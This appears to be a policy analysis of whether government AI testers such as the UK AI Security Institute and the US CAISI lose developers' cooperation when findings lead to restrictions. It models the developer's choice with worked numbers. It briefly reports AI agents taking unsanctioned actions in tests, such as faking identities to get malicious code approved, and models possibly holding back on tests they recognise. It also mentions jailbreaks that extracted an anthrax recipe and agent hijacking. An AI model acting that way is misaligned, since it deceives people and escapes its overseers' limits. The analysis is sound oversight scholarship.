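# How adverse findings could cost government AI testers their access to models

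## Government AI testers and the consent they depend on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test the most capable AI models, often before developers release them to the public. They look for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. Both depend on the consent of the developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others), which can give them access to one model and refuse it for the next. Governments have learned a good deal this way about systems that nobody outside the company could otherwise have examined. But if a tester's findings can lead its government to restrict a model, the developer has a reason to show the tester less.

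### What the institutes do, and on what terms

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced Britain's AI Security Institute in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

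*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account from its first year, describes four areas of testing: misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on society such as the manipulation of people's beliefs, the ability of AI systems to act on their own in ways that might limit human oversight, and safeguards, the measures that stop a model from complying with dangerous requests. The institute's current research list also includes a topic that is important to this report, how well AI systems can conduct AI research.

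AISI tests models both before and after release. In its first year it described a better schedule, with tests at intervals throughout a model's life: when the model overtakes the previous best during training, when the developer adds new tools to it, and when outsiders find new ways to draw out its abilities. AISI estimated that a light, automated assessment and its report would take one to two weeks. A deep assessment, in which specialists attack the model by hand and researchers may measure how much it helps real people with a task, would take several weeks. A developer that hands over a model ten days before launch therefore rules out the deep assessment, intentionally or not. Such late access is one form of minimal cooperation, in which a developer gives access late, briefly, narrowly or without the useful information. Outsiders will find this much harder to spot than a refusal.

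CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, focuses on national security and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic and OpenAI were the first developers to sign agreements with it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* puts the total at five developers. The agreements cover joint research and the evaluation of models before and after release. They allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other parts of government taking part. NIST said the agreements were for sharing information, "driving voluntary product improvements" and keeping the government informed about what AI can do.

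By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The total is presumably higher now, but the centre has released little information from which outsiders could work it out. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. But in October it issued guidance on incidents during AI training, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with it.

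The initials in that title stand for the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which it had taken by October 2026. The change is in line with an executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISI here means the centre under either name.

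The centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget, and its leadership is unsettled. One director lasted only days in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. A developer deciding what to share has to consider who will read the results, and those readers have changed since the first agreements. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes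 voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that Britain's AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's arrangements, and the committee wants legislation to close them. CAISI's agreements and the August framework are also voluntary. Its October guidance, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, only invites developers to tell the government when an AI agent breaks out of the limits its operators set.

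### What a tester can conclude from each level of access

Developers can give testers different degrees of access, listed below roughly from least to most burdensome for the developer. A company can grant a later item without granting an earlier one.

The minimum access a tester can have is the public interface that any customer uses, which allows testing only after the public already has the model. This is enough to show that safeguards fail. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) described AISI staff asking a chatbot how to make anthrax, being refused, and then sending it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. A failed attempt is much less informative than a successful one, because the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is declining to give it.

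Through a pre-release interface, testers can run the same tests while the developer can still change the model or delay its release. AISI has called this a "step change" in its ability to look ahead. However, the tested version may differ from the one released. AISI has considered doing most of its work on an earlier "proxy" model, but how similar the proxy must be to the released model is an open scientific question. The developer may also be able to see the tester's questions, since they run on its machines. AISI therefore wants companies to guarantee that they will not log the questions, because a developer that did could train a later model on them, even by accident.

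Testers can learn more from versions with reduced safeguards. The developer supplies a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse, or switches off the filters around it, and ideally allows the tester to train it further on particular tasks. NIST says that developers frequently provide CAISI with models of this kind. The tester can then measure the model's underlying ability, which an attacker would have if he stole the model or broke its protections. Comparing this version with the one that has full safeguards also lets the tester estimate how effective the safeguards are. Even with this access, failing to find a dangerous ability is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The AI Security Institute admitted in its first year that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to find everything a motivated attacker could extract. It also thought the science was too young for tests to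 certify a system as safe.

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can hide this text from customers or show them only a summary. A tester who can read it in full has some evidence of why a model behaved as it did. If a model fails a hacking task, for example, the text may show that it made a genuine mistake or that it recognised the test and held back, a possibility that the AI Security Institute (AISI) studies. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitorability defines the term as how far people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Written reasoning is good evidence only to the extent that it matches whatever actually produced the behaviour, and AISI warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

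The last category is the company's internal records, including its own test results, logs of how staff use the models, incident reports, and figures for computing and staff time. These records are evidence about the company as much as about the model. AISI has long asked for the results of developers' internal evaluations so that it can calibrate its own. It is unclear how much more it gets. The institute says that its collaborations give it "privileged access" to developers' approaches, while The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. These accounts may both be right if developers discuss their methods with AISI but do not share their records.

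### Why evidence of research automation is internal

For most of the dangers on the institutes' lists, but not for the automation of AI research, a tester needs little more than a good copy of the model. To find out whether a model can plan a cyberattack, for example, a tester can have it attempt one in a simulated network.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* on how AI is being used to build AI defines AI R&D automation as the growing delegation of research work to AI systems, which already write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments. More capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. At the extreme, this process needs no human intervention and is usually called recursive self-improvement. A research automation milestone is a defined point at which AI systems do a stated share or kind of AI research themselves.

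An institute with access only to the model can test part of whether AI has reached a milestone defined by its share of research. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, includes scores on "simplified AI R&D" tasks. Such a score is evidence that a model could do pieces of the work. It does not establish that a company has handed the work over to the model or that research is moving faster as a result, and the milestone depends on both.

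The relevant models may also be ones that no outsider has seen. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, raised this on 29 November 2026 in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to the summary by Inc. Russia (2026), companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, some of these models may never reach the market, and governments risk learning of their real abilities late. This is a weakness of pre-release testing, because a planned release gives the institute an occasion to ask for the model, and a model built only to speed up a company's own research has no planned release.

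Then there is the matter of what the staff do all day. The same summary gives the figures that the letter drew from the companies:

- At Anthropic, the company's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of research tasks in August 2026, against less than 1% in February. More than 90% of research work involved AI substantially.
- At OpenAI, the average researcher oversaw agent work equivalent to nearly six eight-hour days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. In September the agents' use, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, leaving out shares.

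Nobody could calculate these numbers with only a chatbot subscription or a reduced-safeguard version of the model. The calculations need the company's task lists, usage logs and payroll, as well as its judgement about what counts as "most of the work". The letter's authors acknowledged that much of their data rests on developers' internal assessments. It is also unclear what the numbers imply about speed. Six days of agent work may yield much less than six days of useful research if people discard most of it. Finding out would take more internal material, such as how long comparable projects took before and how often staff rejected the results.

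Experts disagree about how far automation could go. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that grew out of a July 2025 workshop, describes the disagreements and the new evidence that could narrow them. A government that wants to follow the question will need evidence that only the developers hold. AISI has the figures in the letter because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to share them.

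### Where a finding goes

Whether a developer minds a finding depends partly on who receives it. Much of what the institutes learn goes privately to the developer. When AISI's testers break a safeguard, they tell the company, which tries to repair it. "They actually strengthen their system with us," one tester told The New York Times. A developer seems to have little reason to resent this, since it gets expert attackers at no charge and the public never hears about the flaw.

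A published result is riskier for the company, though sometimes welcome. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. In its trends report, AISI wrote that every system it had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. It also reported a result that a developer might want to quote: the time its staff needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had grown from minutes to several hours between model generations. DIGIT noted that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations.

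Advice to ministers goes more directly to people in power. It may stay private, but a developer cannot count on that. The directors' letter is dated 29 November. The next day, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read passages from it to a committee of MPs while arguing for new guardrails, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The government published the letter the same day.

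Developers have most reason to fear a finding that leads to a restriction, such as a delay to a release or a limit on who may use the model. A rule that ties a given result to a restriction is called a trigger. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had something similar in mind in its first year, when it began work on capability thresholds that "should trigger certain actions to mitigate risk". It has since disclaimed the role of enforcer, saying in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

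That disclaimer may reassure companies less than it is meant to. A test becomes a trigger once developers expect ministers or the White House to act on a certain kind of result, even if the institute has no power of its own and there is no written rule. A result first shared in a private report could later become grounds for a ban, and the developer has to decide whether to lend the model before it knows if that will happen. An adverse finding here means any result or judgement that a developer would prefer its government not to act on.

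There are three positions on whether governments can act on adverse findings without losing the access that makes those findings possible. One is that they cannot, because developers who expect restrictions will withhold their models or cooperate as little as they can. Another is that developers will keep cooperating because they gain more from government testing than they stand to lose. The third is that governments should make access to models and company records a legal right, so that it does not depend on developers' choice.

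## The case that findings with consequences will close off access

In the summer and autumn of 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, defended voluntary testing. On 8 July he told Parliament that legislation could eventually have a place, but that AISI was already getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). ITPro's *Reports* quotes him as saying in August that the priority was public safety rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism". By October, after reports that AISI had lost access to some new models, he sounded more guarded. He said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

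Analysts outside government are blunter. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote that AISI relies on "the goodwill of frontier labs" and can no longer be certain of it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper written after talks with industry, academia and civil society, opposed making AISI a regulator because that would undermine its position as a trusted technical body.

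Together, though not individually, these remarks suggest the argument that if a government acts on its testers' findings, the testers will soon have less access to models and so produce fewer findings.

### The developer's decision

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to lend an institute an unreleased model. Its choice depends on five quantities:

- B, the benefit of being tested
- R, the cost of refusing
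- p, the chance that testing yields an adverse finding
- q, the chance that such a finding leads to a restriction
- C, the loss from the restriction

If the developer grants access, it gains B and faces an expected loss of p × q × C. If it refuses, it loses R. So it does better by granting access as long as B − (p × q × C) is at least −R, or

B + R ≥ p × q × C.

Companies benefit from government testing. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how its specialists help companies strengthen their safeguards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem" in CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. The article adds that the institutes have national security information that the companies lack. Refusing access would also annoy ministers and might lead to a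 new law. Narayan said in August that Britain could introduce binding rules if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

The value of p depends on what counts as an adverse finding. The New York Times reported that by May 2026 AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. If every flaw counted, p would be close to 1. But developers welcome many of AISI's private reports of such flaws.

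A test that AISI ran in late July gives a better idea of what a company might fear. In 122 runs, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents, 17 involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent created false online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to approve malicious code. AISI identified no real-world harm. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so the results are a poor guide to ordinary use. Even so, eWeek cited them as a reason the debate about compulsory testing had become more urgent. A cautious company could conclude that giving AISI a less restricted version of its model had led to worse publicity.

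Developers have to guess at q. Several of them signed testing agreements with CAISI in May, a day after news broke that the Trump administration was also considering a mandatory review. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, nobody had defined how the two would interact. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that in June the US government issued a directive three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, partly because of a disagreement over a perceived security flaw. Developers have known since then that q is above zero. British ministers have imposed nothing similar, but the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, AISI's founding document, presents an understanding of the technology as the basis for "effective policy and regulatory responses". A developer that read it could hardly assume that findings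 would have no regulatory consequences.

The expected loss should include only the loss that testing adds. If customers or criminals would have discovered a dangerous ability within a week of release, the test brings the trouble forward by a few weeks and perhaps makes it smaller.

Suppose B + R = 30, p = 0.2 and C = 500. These numbers are invented and their units are arbitrary. Then p × C is 100, so the expected loss is 100 × q. At q = 0.1, the expected loss is 10 and the gain is 30, so the developer lends the model. At q = 0.3, the expected loss equals the gain, and above that the developer ends access.

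More generally, access ends when q exceeds (B + R) / (p × C). If C doubles to 1,000, the limit falls from 0.3 to 0.15. If p doubles as well, it falls to 0.075. I doubt any company does this calculation with real figures, but its executives must have some view of each quantity. A minister's speech or a restriction on a rival may be enough to raise their estimate of q overnight, so the institute could lose access even if it has done nothing differently.

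### Why developers seldom refuse outright

Access is all or nothing in the inequality, but a developer can also give the institute less than it asked for. Let B = 10 and R = 20, and suppose that minimal cooperation halves both the benefit of testing and the chance of an adverse finding. Assume it also avoids all the harm of refusing, since the company can still announce that a government has tested its model. The table shows the developer's expected gain or loss from each choice.

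| q | Full access | Minimal cooperation | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 2.5 | −20 |
| 0.2 | −10 | −5 | −20 |
| 0.4 | −30 | −15 | −20 |
| 0.6 | −50 | −25 | −20 |

On these numbers, the developer's best choice is full access when q is below 0.1, as little cooperation as possible without refusing when q is between 0.1 and 0.5, and refusal when q is above 0.5. The quality of testing therefore starts to fall well before q reaches the 0.3 at which access ended in the simpler calculation, and a government that counted only refusals would miss the decline.

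This depends heavily on the assumption that the company loses no reputation or goodwill by cooperating minimally. If it lost 10 units, because the institute noticed and ministers minded, minimal cooperation would never beat both alternatives. Institutes therefore have good reason to record how much access they received as well as whether they received any.

The simplest way for a company to restrict access is to leave testers too little time, either by delivering the model late or by allowing only a few days of testing. Both rule out a deep assessment, and the company can blame its launch schedule, often truthfully.

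A company can also send testers a weaker checkpoint (a copy of the model saved earlier in training) or a version with all the filters still on. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which the model that a government tests has little bearing on the products that people use. This can happen without deceit, because companies change their models all the time, and even small changes after the test can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably.

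A developer could also withhold information about itself. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, access in 2024 usually meant sending prompts to a model through an interface, with no way to examine its training data. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that developers act as gatekeepers and can favour research that suits their own priorities or is less commercially threatening. That finding concerns outside researchers, but a developer could treat governments the same way. It might allow extensive cyber testing, which brings skilled help with fixing flaws, but share nothing about how its staff use AI.

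A company can also give full access but restrict what the tester may publish. AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Some secrecy is sensible. The New York Times agreed for safety reasons not to name the chatbot that gave AISI's testers a recipe for anthrax, though this also spared the developer bad publicity. The US testing framework goes further, since only the participating companies are to know its details, according to The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Such secrecy lowers q by keeping the public from pressing for a restriction, but it does less to stop officials who have read the results from imposing one.

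It is hard to know how much of developers' minimal cooperation comes from fear of restrictions. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the pre-release access it had requested for their latest models. AISI had no power to block a release at the time, so fear of its findings seems an unlikely explanation. Trade secrets, deadlines and demands on staff time could explain it just as well. By July 2026, according to Narayan, AISI was getting recent core models from three leading developers. Defenders of the voluntary system can fairly point out that access improved while AISI remained advisory. But this is only one case, and the developers may have had other reasons to cooperate more.

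### Choosing between institutes

A developer with two government testers can deny one of them access and still say that a government has tested its model, so it has less to lose by refusing either one.

A developer can launch a major model without giving AISI access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Anthropic had given the model to US testers and said that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. British officials thought the decision pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. A White House request was the reported reason for withholding the models that followed later that month. Neither explanation involves an adverse finding, so the episode is weak evidence that developers withheld access because of AISI's results. OpenAI did let AISI test GPT-6 Astra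 before its release.

An American developer has more to fear from restrictions by its own government, which can reach its staff, computers and exports, than from Britain, which can close a market of nearly 70 million people. If restrictions were all that mattered, American developers might prefer to show their models to AISI. But refusing Washington also has worse consequences than refusing Britain, and Washington will learn of any finding that AISI publishes anyway. CAISI, meanwhile, has stopped publishing its safety reports. Working with AISI therefore carries a high risk of publicity for an American developer, while refusing it has fairly mild consequences, so I think AISI is the easier of the two to drop.

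A company that did so could give respectable reasons. CEPA warns that competing national standards could leave companies with a confusing patchwork of overlapping evaluations. RUSI says the White House's June executive order also envisages a voluntary preview for the US government before any other "trusted partner". A developer could say it was avoiding duplicate tests or letting the US government go first, and AISI would find it hard to prove otherwise.

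### Why research automation is the hardest case

Developers hope that tests for most dangers will find nothing. No company sets out to build a model that helps people make anthrax. But several companies are trying to automate their own research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that they could fully automate it by 2028. A company that succeeds in automating its research will produce a finding that it would rather its government did not act on, so p in the inequality rises towards 1 as the company gets closer to its goal.

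A restriction on automated research would also be a larger loss for the developer, because it would limit the work of building new models. If a model is too good at hacking, the developer can delay its release or sell it to fewer customers, as Anthropic did with the first Mythos model, and keep building the next one.

Fist and colleagues propose a fairly mild version. The government would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, it would get government incentives to move computing power and staff into spreading existing AI more widely or making research automation safer. They argue that AI could still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today.

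Even so, a company would fall behind if it had to move its best researchers and its rivals did not. If the thresholds relied on evidence that companies volunteered, the most candid company might well be the first one the government could show had crossed a threshold. Fist and colleagues want policies that don't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies, and candid companies seem to need the same protection. Several industry leaders have said they would support managing the pace of AI development, which suggests C would be smaller if a restriction applied to everyone at once.

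If B + R stays at 30 in the worked example but p rises to 0.8 and C to 2,000, access ends once q exceeds 30 / 1,600, or just under 2%. A developer that thought a restriction unlikely would still end access if it couldn't rule one out.

The left-hand side of the inequality is probably smaller too. AISI's specialists know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a developer may not, but they can teach it less about how productive its own researchers are. A developer can also refuse more easily when outsiders do not know what to ask for. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes companies' public disclosure about how they develop AI as minimal. An institute can hardly complain about not receiving an internal study it has never heard of, as it could about a model the company has just launched.

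According to Fist and colleagues, Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models put AI on a new, faster trend, while independent figures from the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The companies' internal records would help explain the difference, and a company could leave the disagreement unsettled by keeping them private.

Withholding access is also more likely to work when a model speeds up research inside the company, because the model may never be released. If a developer hides the hacking ability of a model that it then releases, customers and criminals will probably discover it. Without the company's cooperation, the government might not learn enough about an internal model to impose any restriction, so nearly all of the company's expected loss from a restriction comes from its decision to cooperate. Losing access to these models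 would be bad for the public. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that automated development could improve dangerous capabilities so quickly that governments fail to recognise new threats and act too late.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI figures on research automation for its directors' letter to the prime minister in November 2026, which is some evidence against this argument. But no British rule tied those figures to a restriction, and the government's response was gentle. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December, 10 Downing Street announced that the prime minister had asked AI companies to be transparent and was offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation. People on either side of this argument would expect companies to share their figures when q is low, as it apparently was here. A better test would be whether they share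 the next set after a government has said that it will slow them down if the figures reach a particular level.

### Keeping findings advisory

People who accept this argument want governments to keep q low and developers to believe that it is low. One way is to keep findings advisory, so that the institute reports what it found and ministers decide what to do, with no rule that a given test score leads to a ban. British ministers have mostly described AISI in these terms. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd replied that it was committed to scientific research and that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

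A government can also separate the tester from the enforcer. The Tony Blair Institute offered the National Data Guardian as a model for AISI. This office produces guidance on health data and has statutory independence from the health department, but the Information Commissioner's Office holds the power to punish. Such a split achieves little if the tester passes everything it learns to the enforcer. The Tony Blair Institute also wanted AISI to share relevant information with regulators so that they could hold developers to their safety commitments, and a developer's lawyers would surely notice that test results could reach an enforcer this way. For the split to lower q, it would need some form of protected reporting, which aviation has long used, under which officials may not use information given for safety purposes to punish the person or firm that gave it.

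Agreeing on publication terms before testing starts would also help. The institute and the developer could settle who sees a draft, how long the developer may delay publication while it repairs a flaw, and which details stay secret. A company that can refuse access might use that power to demand a veto over publication. It seems reasonable for the institute to accept a fixed delay in return for access, but not to let the developer suppress its conclusions. The agreement could also specify the model version, the length of the test and the records the developer will provide, which would make minimal cooperation easier to spot.

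Governments could also raise the other side of the inequality by offering companies more benefits. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies might exchange transparency about their internal systems for access to energy and better security from the government. This could help at the margin, but in the research automation example even a q of 0.1 gives an expected loss of 160, against a B + R of 30, so the government would have to add benefits worth another 130.

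Ministers can raise R by threatening to legislate if companies withhold their models, because companies then have more to lose by refusing access. But threatening to legislate if the tests go badly makes cooperation riskier for them. Narayan's statement that Britain would consider regulation if the present arrangements no longer protected the public could be read as either threat.

The main objection is that findings are not worth protecting if they can never have consequences. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that evaluations are "meaningless" without the power to block dangerous models or remove unsafe products from the market. It compared AI with medicines, where a regulator makes the final decision on whether a company may sell a drug. Most people would think it pointless to test drugs to the manufacturer's own standards with no power to refuse approval.

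The reply is that many findings are useful even if they don't lead to a restriction. The New York Times reported in May that AISI's testers got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and a company can fix such a flaw once it knows about it. AISI also works with Britain's security agencies to prepare for new threats, and a government that knows what kind of attack is coming can strengthen its defences while the model stays on sale. A power to ban dangerous models is also of limited use if officials can't tell which models are dangerous.

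I find this argument persuasive for flaws that a company wants to fix or that others can defend against. It is much weaker for research automation, where the only adequate response might be for the company to slow down. If a government had promised never to require a slowdown, its institute could do little more than tell the public that the danger was growing. A more defensible version of the argument would accept a low but nonzero q. Ministers would name in advance a few grave dangers that could lead to a restriction and treat all other findings as advisory.

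Even that promise would be hard to keep. Andy Burnham read passages from the AISI directors' letter to MPs the day after it was dated. A prime minister who learned of something worse would be under great pressure to act, whatever his predecessors had told the companies, and the companies presumably know this when they decide what to share.

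## The case that developers will keep cooperating

Developers have let governments test their models for years without any law requiring it. People who expect this to continue think that B and R in the access decision are larger than pessimists suppose, and that refusing a test protects a company less than it seems to.

### What a developer gets from being tested

The institutes sometimes find flaws that a company has missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's team found two flaws but at first thought them useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. The team then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using and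 impersonated the user on other websites. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, all of which were fixed before the model's release in 2025, according to CEPA. The institutes also have classified knowledge that a company could not get by hiring good hackers elsewhere.

Testing also helps a developer persuade customers, who can't check its safety claims themselves. The developer can't publish all its evidence because, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains, some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. But an outsider who has seen the evidence can publish a conclusion. A Fortune article (August 2026) compared this with financial audits, which became an expected sign of corporate credibility, and suggested that it could also make insurance possible. Insurers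 currently have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks from AI.

Finally, cooperating may lower a company's risk of facing a hasty ban. Ministers who hear about a dangerous ability from their own testers, weeks before release, have time to prepare for it and are less likely to rush into a ban than if they first heard about it from the news.

### Why silence can be expensive

Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, explained why sellers might reveal bad news even if no law required it. Their argument, known as unravelling, assumes that a seller knows the quality of his product and can prove it at no cost, and that buyers notice when he offers no proof.

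Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are each about to release a model. Customers would pay 90 for Alder's model, 60 for Birch's and 30 for Cedar's if they knew how safe each one was. Customers know these three values, but not which model has which value. A developer can prove its model's value by letting an institute test the model and publish the result.

If all three refuse, customers pay the average, 60, for any of the models. Alder can get 90 by accepting a test, so it accepts. Customers then know that the two untested models are worth 60 and 30, and will pay only 45 for either. Birch can get 60 by accepting a test, so it accepts too. Customers can then work out that Cedar's model is worth 30, so Cedar gains nothing by refusing.

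Officials can reason the same way customers do. If most developers submit to testing, a minister will assume the worst of one that refuses, so R grows as more companies cooperate. R can also shrink when a company withholds access. After Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access, the next company to do the same had less to justify.

Unravelling also requires that disclosure bring the developer little loss. Birch gains only 15 by accepting a test, so it will refuse if it expects to lose more than 15 from a restriction triggered by the result. Customers then can't tell it apart from Cedar. A trigger can therefore stop the process halfway, with only the safest developer still willing to be tested.

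### When outsiders accept an excuse

Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that unravelling can fail even if disclosure costs nothing. Investors may not know whether a manager has any information to disclose, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

The same thing can happen if a developer might have an innocent reason for refusing a test. Imagine 60 developers, 20 each like Alder, Birch and Cedar. Half of each kind can't be tested, perhaps because of a deadline, and customers can't tell which half. Of the 30 that can be tested, the Alders and Birches accept and the 10 Cedars refuse. The untested group then contains the 30 developers that couldn't be tested, whose models are worth 60 on average, and the 10 Cedars that refused, whose models are worth 30. Customers will pay the group's average, so each Cedar that refused gets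 52.5 for a model worth 30.

If only one developer in ten had a good excuse, the same calculation would give 37.5. So the penalty for silence depends heavily on how many believable excuses there are, and in 2026 developers had plenty. They could cite a launch schedule, duplicate tests by another government or a request from the White House.

Research automation comes closest to Dye's original case, because outsiders may not know whether a company has measured how much AI speeds up its own research. If the company publishes nothing, they can't tell whether it found alarming results or never did the study.

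An institute could remove some of the excuses by publishing what it asked each developer for, when it asked and what it received. Outsiders also need a way to compare tests, because a developer that allowed six weeks of narrow testing can call its model "independently assessed" as truthfully as one that opened its records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels and argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If customers and ministers used such a scale, it would be harder for a company that granted little access to pass for one that granted a lot.

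### Cooperating to keep the law away

Companies may also cooperate because they fear a stricter law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out the theory in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). People who want a law have to organise and lobby for it, which is expensive. If an industry voluntarily gives them part of what they want, campaigning for the rest may no longer be worth the expense.

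Suppose a law would be worth 10 to campaigners and getting it passed would take resources worth 6. If the industry volunteers changes worth slightly more than 4, the law would add less than 6, so the campaigners have no reason to act. The industry has then conceded less than half of what the law would have demanded. If the campaign has only an even chance of success, its expected value is 5, which is less than the resources it would take. The industry can then avoid a campaign without offering anything, so voluntary concessions last only as long as the threat of a law.

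Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals in American states. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, and found that companies cut their releases more where the threat was greater.

In May 2026 the threat to AI developers looked serious. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, 15 months after Donald Trump had set out to free AI from government constraints. By the end of September the threat looked much weaker, at least in Washington. Robles' *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported that the vice president was praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The law firm Crowell & Moring's client note,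 *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), contrasted this approach with the president's June order on testing before release and quoted him describing it as corporate "self-policing".

Developers still have some reason to worry about legislation. From January 2028 an Illinois law will require the largest developers to commission independent audits, according to MINT Lab. The White House's new task force was due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. But American legislation mainly gives developers a reason to please American officials. It does little to help AISI, which has to rely on whatever credible threats British ministers can make.

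### If the defect would come out anyway

The pessimists' worked examples left out the chance that others would find the same defect after release and the government would then impose the same restriction.

Let d be the chance that a defect would come out without the test. A developer that grants access still gets B and expects to lose p × q × C. A developer that refuses loses R and also expects to lose d × p × q × C. So granting access is the better choice as long as

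B + R ≥ (1 − d) × p × q × C.

In the earlier example, B + R was 30, p was 0.2 and C was 500, and the developer ended access once q exceeded 0.3. If d is 0.6, refusing access avoids only 40% of the expected loss. The p that matters for the decision therefore falls from 0.2 to 0.08, the right-hand side becomes 40 × q, and the developer keeps granting access until q reaches 0.75. The government could then restrict a model after most adverse findings without losing access.

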